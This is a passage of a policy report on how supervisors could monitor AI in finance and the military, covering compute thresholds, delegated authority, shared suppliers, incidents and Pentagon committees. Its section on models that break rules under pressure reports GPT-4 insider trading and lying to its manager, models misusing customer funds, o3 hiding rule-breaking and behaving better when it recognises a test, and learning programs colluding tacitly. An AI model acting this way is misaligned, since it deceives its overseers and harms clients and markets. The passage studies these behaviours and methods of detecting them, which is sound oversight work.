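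*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) examines the same question in financial markets. Its simulated market has a few speculators with private information about an asset's value, other investors who trade for unrelated reasons, and a market maker who sets the price after seeing the total order flow. A speculator who trades heavily on good news pushes the price up and reduces the profit for everyone who has the same news, so each speculator earns more if all of them hold back. The researchers replaced the speculators with Q-learning programs that could not communicate.

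The programs learned to under-react to their information and earned more than competition would allow, as *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises the result. Prices became less informative, and trading became more expensive for other investors.

Dou and colleagues identified two routes to this outcome. One relies on punishment. When an unusual price suggests that someone has traded too aggressively, the programs trade aggressively themselves for a while, which wipes out the extra profit. This works only if prices reveal enough about what rivals have done, and it disappears when prices are very efficient or the information gap between traders is very large.

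The other route is called "artificial stupidity". Suppose a program trades aggressively and loses money through bad luck. It lowers its estimate of that action's value and stops trying it, so it never corrects the estimate. If the action had made money by luck, the program would have repeated it and soon corrected the estimate. Over time this lopsided learning makes all the programs too cautious in the same way, which looks like a cartel. This can happen even in efficient markets.

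Related models give similar results. Cont and Xiong (2024) simulated competing market makers, who profit from the gap between their buying and selling prices. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) reports that the gap in their simulation settled above the competitive level, and extends the question to a larger group of traders.

The speed of this learning matters because an algorithm that needs millions of rounds in an unchanging market may never learn to collude in a real one. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026), algorithms using a newer learning method could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods in a simulated market with two sellers. In 36% of simulations, they learned to punish a one-period price cut severely enough to make it unprofitable.

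If sellers change their prices once a day, 50,000 periods take about 137 years, but at one decision a second they take about 14 hours, and trading programs decide at least that often. But Frick studied two identical sellers with steady demand, while real markets have many participants and frequent surprises. Nobody has published a confirmed case of trading programs that learned on their own to collude in a real market.

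Collusion between trading programs that don't communicate would be hard to spot, because competition authorities usually look for messages or meetings. Trading records would show cautious orders, which might equally reflect sensible risk limits. An investigator would learn more by running copies of the programs in a simulated market, forcing one to trade aggressively, and watching whether the others retaliate. Even this test would miss programs that collude only by all trading cautiously, because they don't retaliate.

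### Models that break rules under pressure

Language models raise a different problem, because they can interpret a rule correctly and still break it. *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) gives the best-known demonstration, with GPT-4 acting as a trading agent at a fictional company. The agent's manager wrote that the company urgently needed better results, the agent's search for safe trades failed, and a colleague predicted a poor quarter. The agent then received a tip about an unannounced merger. It had been told that management disapproved of insider trading.

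GPT-4 traded on the tip in about three-quarters of the runs. In roughly nine out of ten of those cases, it gave its manager a false reason for the trade. When the manager asked directly whether it had known about the merger, it usually repeated the lie. It traded on the tip less often when the researchers reduced the pressure.

GPT-4 is now obsolete and the test used one invented story, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's models. In *Chat Bankman-Fried* (2024), Biancotti and colleagues at the Bank of Italy varied the conditions more systematically. They had several models play the head of a financial firm who could misuse customers' money to pay its debts. The models differed greatly in how often they misused the money. Higher expected profits and weaker regulation generally made misuse more likely, as an economist would predict of people.

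Training can reduce such behaviour, at least in tests. OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research reported in 2025 that a new training method cut hidden rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4% of test cases, most of them outside finance. But the model also became more likely to recognise that it was being tested, and this recognition reduced the misbehaviour. Part of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

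Another approach is to check the model's internal activity for signs of deception. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), trained a simple detector on the internal activity of Llama 3.3, a model whose weights anyone can download. One test used a version of the insider-trading story. When set to flag 1% of ordinary, honest conversations, the detector caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers. They still judged it too weak to rely on as a defence. A trading desk that rents its model usually cannot use this method, because the developer does not let customers see the model's internal activity.

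Human traders also break rules for profit and lie about it. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports a November 2026 speech in which Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, argued that delegating to someone whose aims differ from yours is an old problem. In his view, it calls for good governance and transparency rather than new regulations. The comparison is fair for a single trader but fits less well when hundreds of desks use the same model, because they would all share its weaknesses.

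### What firms have handed to AI agents

The best public evidence on actual use is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (26 October 2026), a survey conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British markets and firms' conduct. Of the 196 firms that replied, 105 completed the full version, which contained the questions on agents. The results describe only the firms that answered, and nobody audited their answers.

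Among the 105, 80% had deployed AI agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the breakdown, in which one firm could appear several times:

| Most that the agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Carry out actions within preset rules | 46% |
| Act alone, but need approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and finish actions with little human involvement | 2% |

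The 46% deserves at least as much attention as the 2% (about two firms) that most coverage emphasised. Nearly half of these firms have agents that carry out actions without a person doing the last step, and how safe this is depends on how tight the preset rules are. The figures count firms rather than agents, so a bank with one such agent counts as much as a bank with a thousand.

Few firms use agents for the riskiest tasks. No more than 9% used them to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, or expected to within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). These restrictions presumably apply to newer AI, not ordinary high-frequency trading programs.

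GoCardless, a payments company, claims in its press release *Black Friday* that in September 2026 it took the first payment an AI agent made between bank accounts in Britain. The payment was a recurring charity donation, and a person remained in the loop. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports the FCA's view that agents can already manage payments and investments and deal with other agents.

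The main danger from payment agents is probably fraud, since a criminal who tricks an agent can use the authority its owner gave it. A wider danger is a bank run. If many savers told their agents to find the safest bank, a false rumour could make those agents withdraw deposits together, faster than a bank could raise cash. This is hypothetical, but in 2023 depositors at Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day using little more than phones and group chats.

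In a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries, 76% expected AI to make risk and credit decisions autonomously at scale by 2031, and 42% had no defined way to switch off a model that crossed its limits. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) notes that SAS and Microsoft took part in the research. Both sell software for this work, so they benefit if banks feel behind and badly prepared.

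### When many firms use the same model

Financial firms get much of their AI from other companies. Third-party systems made up 39% of the systems in the British survey and 53% of those that firms rated highly important. The three largest cloud and computing companies accounted for 79% of reported relationships with cloud and computing providers, and the three largest model suppliers accounted for 54% of those with model suppliers, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Only 24% of firms relied on deep technical understanding of third-party systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves. For the most important third-party systems, 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts.

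Shared models matter because diversity normally protects a market. If one fund buys by mistake and another sells by mistake, the errors partly cancel out. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* points out that this protection depends on the errors being independent, which they may not be when agents share training data or an underlying model.

A short calculation shows how much protection a market could lose. Suppose N firms each hold a position that varies around zero with standard deviation s, and any two positions have correlation r. The variance of the total is Ns² + N(N − 1)rs², where the first part comes from the firms separately and the second from the pairs. Dividing by N² and taking the square root gives the standard deviation of the average position:

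s × √((1 + (N − 1)r) / N)

If 50 firms' positions each have a standard deviation of s, the standard deviation of their average is 0.14s when the positions are uncorrelated and 0.56s, about four times as large, when each pair has a correlation of 0.3. If s is $100 million, the higher correlation raises the standard deviation of the firms' combined position from about $0.7 billion to $2.8 billion. At that correlation, the 50 firms offer only as much diversity as about three independent ones.

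Adding more firms would barely help. With a correlation of 0.3, the figure is still 0.55s for 100 firms, and it falls little further however many join. A supervisor would have to compare firms to see the problem, because each firm on its own still has a standard deviation of s.

The correlation of 0.3 is an illustration, and nobody has published a good estimate for firms that share a language model. Firms give a model different data, instructions and limits, and have a reason to differ, because a popular trade earns less. But correlation tends to rise in a crisis, when falling prices push firms into selling the same assets. In August 2007, several American funds that had arrived at similar mathematical strategies without sharing a model suffered sudden, large losses while the overall share market moved little. Khandani and Lo, in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, suggested that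 one large fund's hurried sales had set off the others.

Shared credit models would fail more slowly. If many banks use one supplier's model and it underestimates the risk of a certain kind of mortgage, they will all lend too much on such mortgages. The loans would look healthy for years, and each bank's figures would seem to confirm the others'. When borrowers began to default, the banks would all need to cut lending at once.

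British regulators have begun to take the market-wide risk more seriously. In April 2026 the Bank of England judged in its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that presented systemic risk. By November its Financial Policy Committee was examining how AI agents at different firms might react to similar information and amplify market swings (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). The two positions are compatible because the later one concerns what may happen as use expands.

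### Why the Financial Stability Board puts cyber risk first

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20 finance ministers and central bank governors in late August 2026. According to the FSB's summary of the letter (FSB, 2026), cyber risk is the most immediate concern about frontier models. It seems safer to read this as a comparison among the risks from frontier models, because Bailey also warned about government debt, private credit and borrowing to buy shares. Some newspapers instead reported cyber risk as the top threat to the whole financial system.

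Cyber risk comes first partly because criminals can use AI agents against a bank that has never used one. Collusion and correlated trading become serious only if financial firms delegate more decisions to AI. The British survey suggests that firms are doing this cautiously, while attackers have no reason to limit their own use of AI.

In May 2026 the British finance ministry, the Bank of England and the FCA stated that current frontier models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could do in cyber operations, and worked faster and more cheaply (*UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models*, Insurance Journal, 2026). Bailey's letter followed several incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others had attacked outside organisations during tests.

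The most important change is that banks have less time to repair flaws in their software. When someone finds a flaw, the software's maker issues a repair, and every bank that uses the software must install it before a criminal exploits the flaw. Banks test repairs first, because a bad one could stop payments. *When machines attack*, from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), describes how frontier models greatly shorten the time between discovery and attack. Banks must then choose between leaving the flaw open and installing a repair they have barely tested. CNA's *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability, watchdog says* notes that faster repairs may create problems of their own.

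A break-in at a supplier shared by many firms can cause a crisis. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide, including some at banks. An intruder who controlled such an update could do more damage. Bailey asked firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms" and to be able to rebuild their systems from bare machines, according to Hindustan Times' *G20 Warned Of Growing Threat to Financial Stability*. Even a short failure could do lasting damage if customers stopped trusting their bank's records.

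Frontier models help defenders too, but *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a BIS bulletin named after a powerful Anthropic model, suggests that attacking may take fewer resources than defending. An attacker needs only one way in, while a bank has to protect old and new systems together. Access to the models may also be unequal. The US government at one point restricted Mythos to American nationals, and a foreign bank that cannot use the best model may be slower to find its own weak points.

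Market infrastructure is the most worrying target because so many firms depend on it. It has also been slower to adopt AI. DIGIT reported that 57% of infrastructure firms in the 2024 edition of the British survey used AI, compared with 94% of international banks. Slower adoption makes a clearing house's own AI less likely to cause a disastrous mistake, but it offers little protection against an outside attack and may leave the clearing house with weaker defences.

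Firms broadly share the FSB's view. In the 2026 survey, 57% rated the present risk of large-scale AI-related cyber attacks as high or severe, and 80% expected it to be high or severe within one to three years. These firms would have to pay for better defences, so their concern is somewhat more credible than a supplier's warning. But the survey records opinions about the risk, which are weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed.

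### Trading firms that train large models

A trading firm can also become an AI developer. High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng co-founded in the mid-2010s, used machine learning to predict prices, which required powerful chips. By 2021 it had built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, which the United States later banned from export to China. In April 2023 High-Flyer announced that it would pursue artificial general intelligence. That July it set up DeepSeek as a separate company and funded its research.

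DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests, and anyone could download it. On 27 January, as investors reacted to the news, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. DeepSeek's sister company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, has a conflict of interest because DeepSeek's releases can move share prices like this, though there is no public evidence that High-Flyer traded on the release.

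High-Flyer's cluster was large enough for serious work on general models. An A100 can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second. If 10,000 of them ran at 40% of that speed for 100 days, they would perform about 10²⁵ operations, roughly half the research group Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4. A financial supervisor would have had little reason to ask about this capacity, because the chips did not make the fund's trades riskier.

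Other trading firms have comparable numbers of chips, if their own statements are accurate. XTX Markets, based in London, has said its research cluster contains more than 25,000 graphics processors, and it is building data centres in Finland at a cost of over €1 billion. Jane Street, in New York, has told job applicants it has thousands of high-end chips. No outsider has confirmed these figures, and the firms have a reason to sound impressive because they compete with AI companies for researchers.

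Chip counts are easy to misread. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about $5.6 million, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 chips of that generation. Both counts could be right, because the lower one covers only the final training run, not earlier experiments, and the higher one covers everything the two companies could use. A firm's total holdings are the better guide to what it could train next.

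XTX and Jane Street have not released a general-purpose language model, and most of their chips probably process market data. A program that predicts prices from past trades may need a lot of computing power and still be useless for anything else, so a large trading cluster is not necessarily a secret AI laboratory. But a firm with the chips, the engineers and a steady income can move into general-purpose AI quickly. High-Flyer took 20 months from announcing its plan to releasing V3.

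## What a monitor would track

High-Flyer's 10,000 chips probably did not appear in any figure that financial supervisors routinely collected. A monitor notices only changes that show up in its indicators, the quantities it measures at regular intervals. A direct indicator measures the thing that matters, such as the largest payment an agent may make without approval. A proxy is an indirect measure used when the direct figure is unavailable, such as a bank's job advertisements for machine-learning engineers, which are a rough sign of how much AI it is building.

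Indicators for military and financial AI fall into five groups.

| Group | What the monitor measures | Who holds the data | How it misleads | Uses it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Chips, training compute, power, staff, spending | Chip sellers, cloud companies, utilities, operators | Shows what an organisation could build, but not what it has built or bought | Classified frontier development; trading firms that train large models |
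| Capability | Success on tests | Developers and outside testers | Test tasks are tidier than real ones | Cyber operations; frontier development; intelligence analysis |
| Delegated authority | What the system may do unapproved, and how fast | Operators; exchanges, for trades | Human approval may be a formality | Nuclear warning; targeting; autonomous weapons; trading; payment agents |
| Shared providers | Which models, clouds and data each operator depends on | Operators and suppliers | Different products may contain the same model | Credit models; market infrastructure; military command software |
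| Incidents | Harm, and near misses that a person or safeguard stopped | Operators, victims, exchanges | More reports may only mean better reporting | Cyber operations; trading; payment agents; targeting |

Inputs and capability give the earliest warning, because they change before anyone deploys a system. The other three groups give more information about the harm a system could do today.

### Chips, power, staff and spending

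A large training run needs thousands of chips, which someone must buy, house and power, so a monitor can sometimes detect a programme months before a model exists. The purpose of the chips is harder to determine. An A100 draws up to 400 watts, so 10,000 of them draw up to 4 megawatts, and perhaps twice that with servers and cooling. A large factory can use as much, and power use is much the same whether the chips are training a language model or pricing bonds.

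The Pentagon has struggled to count even its own AI specialists, and an outsider who counts job advertisements is unlikely to do better. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, found some years ago that the department could not fully identify its AI workforce or the posts that needed AI skills, according to DefenseScoop's *GAO urges Pentagon to better define and identify its AI workforce*. The GAO recommended that the department make someone responsible for this task and set a timetable. That recommendation was still open in October 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

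Military spending on AI is also unclear. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) found that the Pentagon's nine AI strategies and plans did not fully describe resources and investments. Much of the money is also part of the budgets for aircraft, satellites and other programmes.

In finance, company accounts and patent filings are public, but they can mislead. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) reports that the largest American banks filed more than 1,400 AI-related patent applications in ten years. AI's share of their applications rose for most of that period but levelled off in the last three years, as generative AI was spreading. A monitor who relied on patents might have concluded that the banks were losing interest in AI.

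### How long a cluster takes to reach a legal threshold

Lawmakers have relied on training compute more than on any other input, because a developer can calculate it from four numbers:

C = n × p × u × t

Here C is the total number of operations (FLOP), n the number of chips, p the peak speed of each chip in operations per second, u the fraction of that speed the chips achieve in practice, and t the time in seconds. A cluster of 10,000 A100s at 312 trillion operations a second each and 40% utilisation performs about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that rate, it needs about 8 million seconds, or 93 days, to perform 10²⁵ operations.

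The table repeats the calculation for a larger cluster and for Nvidia's later H100 chip, which peaks at about 989 trillion operations a second at the same numerical precision. The larger cluster has as many processors as XTX Markets says it has, though XTX may use other chips.

| Cluster at 40% utilisation | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 A100s | 93 days | 927 days |
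| 25,000 A100s | 37 days | 371 days |
| 10,000 H100s | 29 days | 293 days |
| 25,000 H100s | 12 days | 117 days |

Utilisation is the number outsiders know least well. The first cluster would need 124 days to reach 10²⁵ at 30% utilisation and 74 days at 50%.

The European Union's AI Act treats a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as a possible systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. California and New York set their thresholds for frontier models at 10²⁶ FLOP. A firm with 10,000 A100s could pass the European threshold in about three months but would need two and a half years to pass the American one, by which time its chips and methods would be out of date.

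A law can also set a threshold for the cluster itself. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on any cluster with a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations a second. Reaching that peak would take about 320,000 A100s, so High-Flyer's cluster had about 3% of that capacity.

### What training compute misses

Developers can train a capable model below these thresholds, as DeepSeek did with V3. DeepSeek reported that V3 uses 37 billion parameters (the numbers set in training) to process each fragment of text, and that it learned from 14.8 trillion fragments. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per fragment, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one.

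Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further for a particular purpose, needs much less compute. A defence contractor with a hundred A100s could download a powerful model and fine-tune it on military documents in nine days, using 10²² FLOP. California's law also counts the compute of the original run, so the total may still exceed the threshold. But the European Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as the model's new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute.

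A ministry or bank that buys access to a finished model uses no training compute. The supplier's declaration may show that the model is powerful, but not that a customer has connected it to a payment system or a targeting screen. This is probably the most important gap, since most ministries and banks are customers of AI companies.

Narrow systems can be dangerous at any level of compute. A program that recognises vehicles or predicts share prices may need only a tiny fraction of 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and Knight Capital's faulty software needed no training. The European law also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and it may not cover a model that a fund trains and uses only for its own trading.

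A fixed compute threshold also covers less as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁵ in a little over three years. The Financial Stability Board notes that reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps, need less investment in training but more computing power each time someone uses them. Computing during use doesn't count towards a training threshold.

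### Testing capability in the operator's own setting

Capability scores avoid the problem of cheap but powerful models, but a model's abilities can be uneven, and real work is untidier than a test. The developer or an outside tester usually holds the results, which cover the model on its own, not the version an operator runs. A bank's version, for instance, may be able to move money when the tested version could not.

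A monitor could keep a private set of tasks from the sector it monitors, such as reconstructing a past clearing failure or finding a planted flaw in a copy of a military network, and run them again whenever the operator changes the model. Private tasks are less likely to have appeared in the training data. Such tests suit cyber operations and intelligence analysis better than cheap autonomous drones, whose danger depends more on where and when their operators release them.

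### Measuring authority

The simplest measure of a system's delegated authority is a list of what it may do without approval, with limits on the size of each action and on how many it can take before someone can stop it. Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes. If the loss had grown evenly, a switch that stopped all trading within five minutes would have held it to about $50 million. A supervisor could make the same estimate for any trading system from its order limits and the time its staff need to shut it down.

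Operators hold most of these data in permission settings and logs. An administrator can expand a system's authority overnight by raising a limit, without any new model, chip or contract. An annual declaration would miss a limit that someone raised in February and lowered in November, so the monitor needs the history of changes as well as the current settings.

Approval times and refusal rates are useful where a person must approve each action, but they are hard to interpret. If officers accept 98% of a system's proposals, the proposals may be excellent or the officers may have stopped checking. Planting known errors among the proposals can help show which is true. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of harmless bags. A targeting cell could do this safely in an exercise, where approving a target doesn't lead to an attack, though staff may be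 more careful when they know it is an exercise.

User counts are a poor substitute for measuring how much authority an AI system has. The Pentagon's chief digital officer said in September 2026 that up to 2 million people a week used the department's GenAI.mil platform, compared with perhaps 80,000 who had used any AI there before, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. But a clerk who drafts a letter with the platform gives it almost no authority, and a warning system with 40 users could have far more.

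### Finding shared dependence

The monitor needs to know which operators rely on each shared supplier, how important the service is to them, and how quickly they could replace it. According to the Financial Stability Board, the three most-used model suppliers accounted for 18% of the suppliers that firms named in British surveys in 2022 and 44% in 2024. The 2026 survey put their share at 54%. The trend is rough because the samples differ between surveys, but the rise is too large to dismiss.

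A list of direct suppliers understates how much banks and militaries depend on the same companies. Two banks may buy fraud software from different companies that both rent the same language model, and both companies may run on the same cloud. Okaz's *البنتاغون يعزز ترسانته الرقمية بشراكات سرية* reports that the Pentagon has agreements for classified AI work with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Reflection. Their roles differ, with Amazon and Microsoft important mainly for their clouds and Nvidia for its chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also among the main cloud providers to banks. A failure at one of these three could therefore affect both sectors, but a financial supervisor would count only the affected banks and a defence committee only the military systems.

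A monitor who examined only procurement records would see little informal use of AI. *Benchmark II*, a report by Afina and Mannsperger for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, relays a Dutch defence official's account of tens of thousands of military personnel using public language models that were not meant for sensitive information. The ministry responded by developing an isolated version.

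### Incidents and near misses

Incident reports are the only indicators that record what went wrong in practice. But serious incidents are rare, and a clean record proves less than it seems to. If a system's true rate of serious error is p, the chance that it makes n independent decisions in unchanging conditions without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the highest error rate that is still reasonably plausible.

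After 1,000 decisions without a serious error, an error rate of 0.3% is still plausible. Maven can reportedly generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, so that rate would mean three serious errors an hour. Conditions also change in war, so the true rate may be even higher.

Near misses are more common than disasters and give a monitor more to learn from. The 97 emails that Knight's staff ignored would have made a useful near-miss report if someone had acted on them in time. But a near miss leaves no victim to complain, so the monitor depends on the operator to record it, and an operator who expects punishment will record fewer. Higher counts are also ambiguous, because a bank that reports ten near misses may have worse systems than one that reports none, or just better logs.

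Incident counts are least useful for nuclear warning, where even one false alarm deserves a full investigation because a monitor cannot wait for a pattern to emerge.

### What financial authorities collect

The Financial Stability Board's October 2025 report is the most detailed public account of monitoring in either sector. The board surveyed its members early that year and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and from one international organisation. A large majority of respondents collected data on AI adoption, mostly by surveying firms. Fewer than half collected monitoring data every year, and none did so more often.

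Most of this reporting was voluntary, so firms with something to hide could decline to answer. Definitions of AI also differed. Some firms counted a bought model they had modified as a third-party system, while others counted it as their own, and this alone could change a country's apparent dependence on suppliers. One authority got a very high response rate to a voluntary survey by keeping the questions simple, which suggests that a short quarterly questionnaire might be more useful than a long one every two years.

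Authorities found specific vulnerabilities much harder to measure than adoption, so the board proposed indicators for each one. It labelled indicators as direct or proxy only for adoption and market correlations, and the classification of the others in this table is therefore a judgement.

| Subject | More direct indicators | Proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Inventories of AI uses by activity, type and importance; share of firms with each use | AI patents; AI job roles; technology and research spending |
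| Dependence on suppliers | Critical services that depend on one supplier; major firms whose critical operations need outside AI | Share of all AI applications that third parties provide; cost and performance of alternatives |
| Market correlations | None available | Firms that use each common model or dataset; statistical links between AI use and price movements; autonomy of models in key markets |
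| Cyber risk | AI-related attacks; incidents inside firms and at AI suppliers | AI uses in cyber defence |
| Model risk and governance | Supervisors' findings of poor model management; extent of automated decisions | AI's share of all the models a firm uses |
| Fraud and disinformation | Fraud that uses generated voices, faces or identities; false AI-made reports that affect markets | Customer complaints |

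Supervisors have the most experience with suppliers, because banks had to manage outsourcing before they used much AI. Even there, few authorities assess how critical each AI service is, and those that do tend to rely on the firms' own ratings. The board found little evidence that anyone examines in depth how easily a firm could switch suppliers.

The most serious gap is in tracking misaligned systems, whose goals or outputs depart from what their developers or users intended. The board could not yet identify specific indicators of misalignment and suggested looking at firms' model inventories and risk management. Yet misalignment is the vulnerability most likely to grow as agents become more capable. One possible measure is a regular test of whether a firm's own agent breaks a rule under pressure, as GPT-4 did in the experiment where it traded on a tip and lied about it. No authority in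 the survey reported running such a test.

### Why there is almost no data on correlated trading

Only a few authorities told the board that they collected any data on market correlations, and some of that data came from asking firms to rank herding against other risks. The board found little evidence so far that AI-driven correlations affect markets, but this is only mildly reassuring because there is so little data.

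The correlation r across firms determines how much diversity the market has lost, but no single firm can report it. Even a supervisor with data on every trade would have to separate the effect of a shared model from the effect of shared news, since funds that use no AI also sell when a central bank raises interest rates. The number of firms using each model shows where to look, but it does not give r.

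Service outages offer one way to estimate how AI use affects trading. The board cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao that compared trading during ChatGPT outages with trading at other times and found robust associations between the outages and trading volume, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. An outage takes the model away from many traders at once and leaves most other conditions unchanged, so the comparison is close to an experiment. But it measures the effect of one public chatbot in calm conditions, and trading agents may have a different effect in a panic.

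A shared stress test would be more direct. The supervisor could give 50 firms the same invented day of prices and news, have each run it through its systems, and compare the resulting orders. It could then calculate r from them and repeat the test with a different shock. The test would leave out how each firm's sales change the prices the others see, unless the supervisor ran several rounds. The board says that neither stress-test results nor measures of interaction between AI models are available yet.

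### What the Pentagon's committees must follow

The nearest military counterpart is the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. Section 1535 of the US National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual defence policy law that took effect in December 2025, required the Secretary of Defense to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. An earlier US Senate bill, *S. 2604* (2025), called it the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Steering Committee. The final law changed the name but kept AGI among the committee's subjects.

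The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) gives the committee six duties:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that approach or achieve AGI;
- analyse where frontier models, agents, chip designs and infrastructure are heading;
- assess how adversaries may use AI, and whether they are pursuing AGI;
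- analyse how advanced AI would affect the department's networks and future commanders;
- prepare a strategy for adoption and oversight, including people's ability to override a system;
- study the threat from adversaries' advanced AI and develop ways to counter it.

These duties cover inputs, capability and authority, but not incidents or dependence on shared suppliers. The law calls for "measurable goals", but only to support decisions about resources and budgets. The committee could fulfil every duty without choosing any measure that would show Congress that the risk had risen.

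The committee's members are all senior defence officials, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They include the chief digital and AI officer. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that the Pentagon renamed that officer's office in November. The department said the office's mission had not changed. Because the members work for the department, the committee contributes to outside monitoring only when it reports. The deputy secretary must send its findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The committee must meet at least once every three months and ends on 31 December 2027.

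Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public material by 30 June showing that the committee existed or had met, and no later announcement seems to have resolved either question. The department does not have to announce the committee's creation or its meetings, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence of delay. Basumallik and colleagues also note that the committee has no dedicated staff or budget, and that busy principals may leave the work to subordinates with less power.

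Section 1533 also creates a team to assess the AI models the department already uses. The team must produce an assessment framework by June 2027 and assess all major systems by January 2028. A system is "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, and the definition excludes systems still in research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues warn that these exclusions may cover the department's most advanced and consequential work. A very capable agent used by a small cyber unit could fall outside the definition, as could a secret model before deployment.

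The existing oversight staff would struggle to take on more work. By February 2026 the Pentagon had filled three of the ten posts in its Responsible AI Division, and by April it had not completed 29 of the 64 efforts in its responsible-AI plan, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). In a GAO survey of officials from ten military AI projects, three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

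Even the number of projects is uncertain. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the October 2026 report on that survey, lists 378 reported AI uses across the department, while Tom's Hardware gave a figure of more than 685 projects tied to weapons alone. The two counts probably use different units. Until the department settles on one unit, nobody can tell whether next year's figure represents growth.

### Fixed thresholds or regular judgement

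A fixed threshold is easy to apply, and everyone knows in advance who falls under it. It also works when officials are busy or reluctant to act. But developers can stay just below it, and a number that seemed sensible when legislators chose it may soon cover the wrong systems. Experts who meet regularly could notice cases a threshold might miss, such as a hedge fund with an unusual number of chips or an AI agent with few users and great authority.

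Expert judgement depends on the experts meeting. The Pentagon's working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because officials had other priorities, and the GAO warned that its meetings could lapse again. Experts from inside an organisation may also hesitate to say that a project the organisation favours is dangerous.

AI is advancing too quickly for long gaps between checks. At the recent doubling rate of METR's time horizon, the length of task that models can complete would grow by a factor of about 1.7 between quarterly meetings, and about 64 over the two years between the passage of section 1533 and its deadline for assessing major systems. Even if real work changes more slowly, a monitor that checks once a year will be working from old information.

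Thresholds work best as a trigger for judgement. The European law already combines thresholds with judgement, since the Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP and the developer of a model above it can argue for an exemption. For ministries and banks, a limit on authority would probably stay useful longer than a limit on compute. A rule that experts must review any agent able to move $10 million without approval means much the same whichever model runs the agent. Someone could evade the limit by splitting one payment into many, so it should apply to the total over an hour or a day.

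### Whether to monitor AI separately

Technology-neutral monitoring records a failure, a dependency or a delegated power whatever technology is involved. It avoids arguments about what counts as AI and would cover Knight's ordinary software as well as a learning system. The authorities that the Financial Stability Board interviewed preferred this approach and planned to use their existing frameworks unless AI-specific ones became necessary. Oezcan (2025), a member of the board's secretariat, likewise noted in the presentation *AI and Financial Stability* that existing frameworks address many of the vulnerabilities, but that gaps in the data call for more work.

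Afina and Mannsperger make a similar argument about defence, warning that technology may outpace rules based on what a system is rather than on what it does and who controls it. Project Maven, for example, reportedly began by adapting a commercial image-recognition program that was readily available online. The software changed little when it was put to military use.

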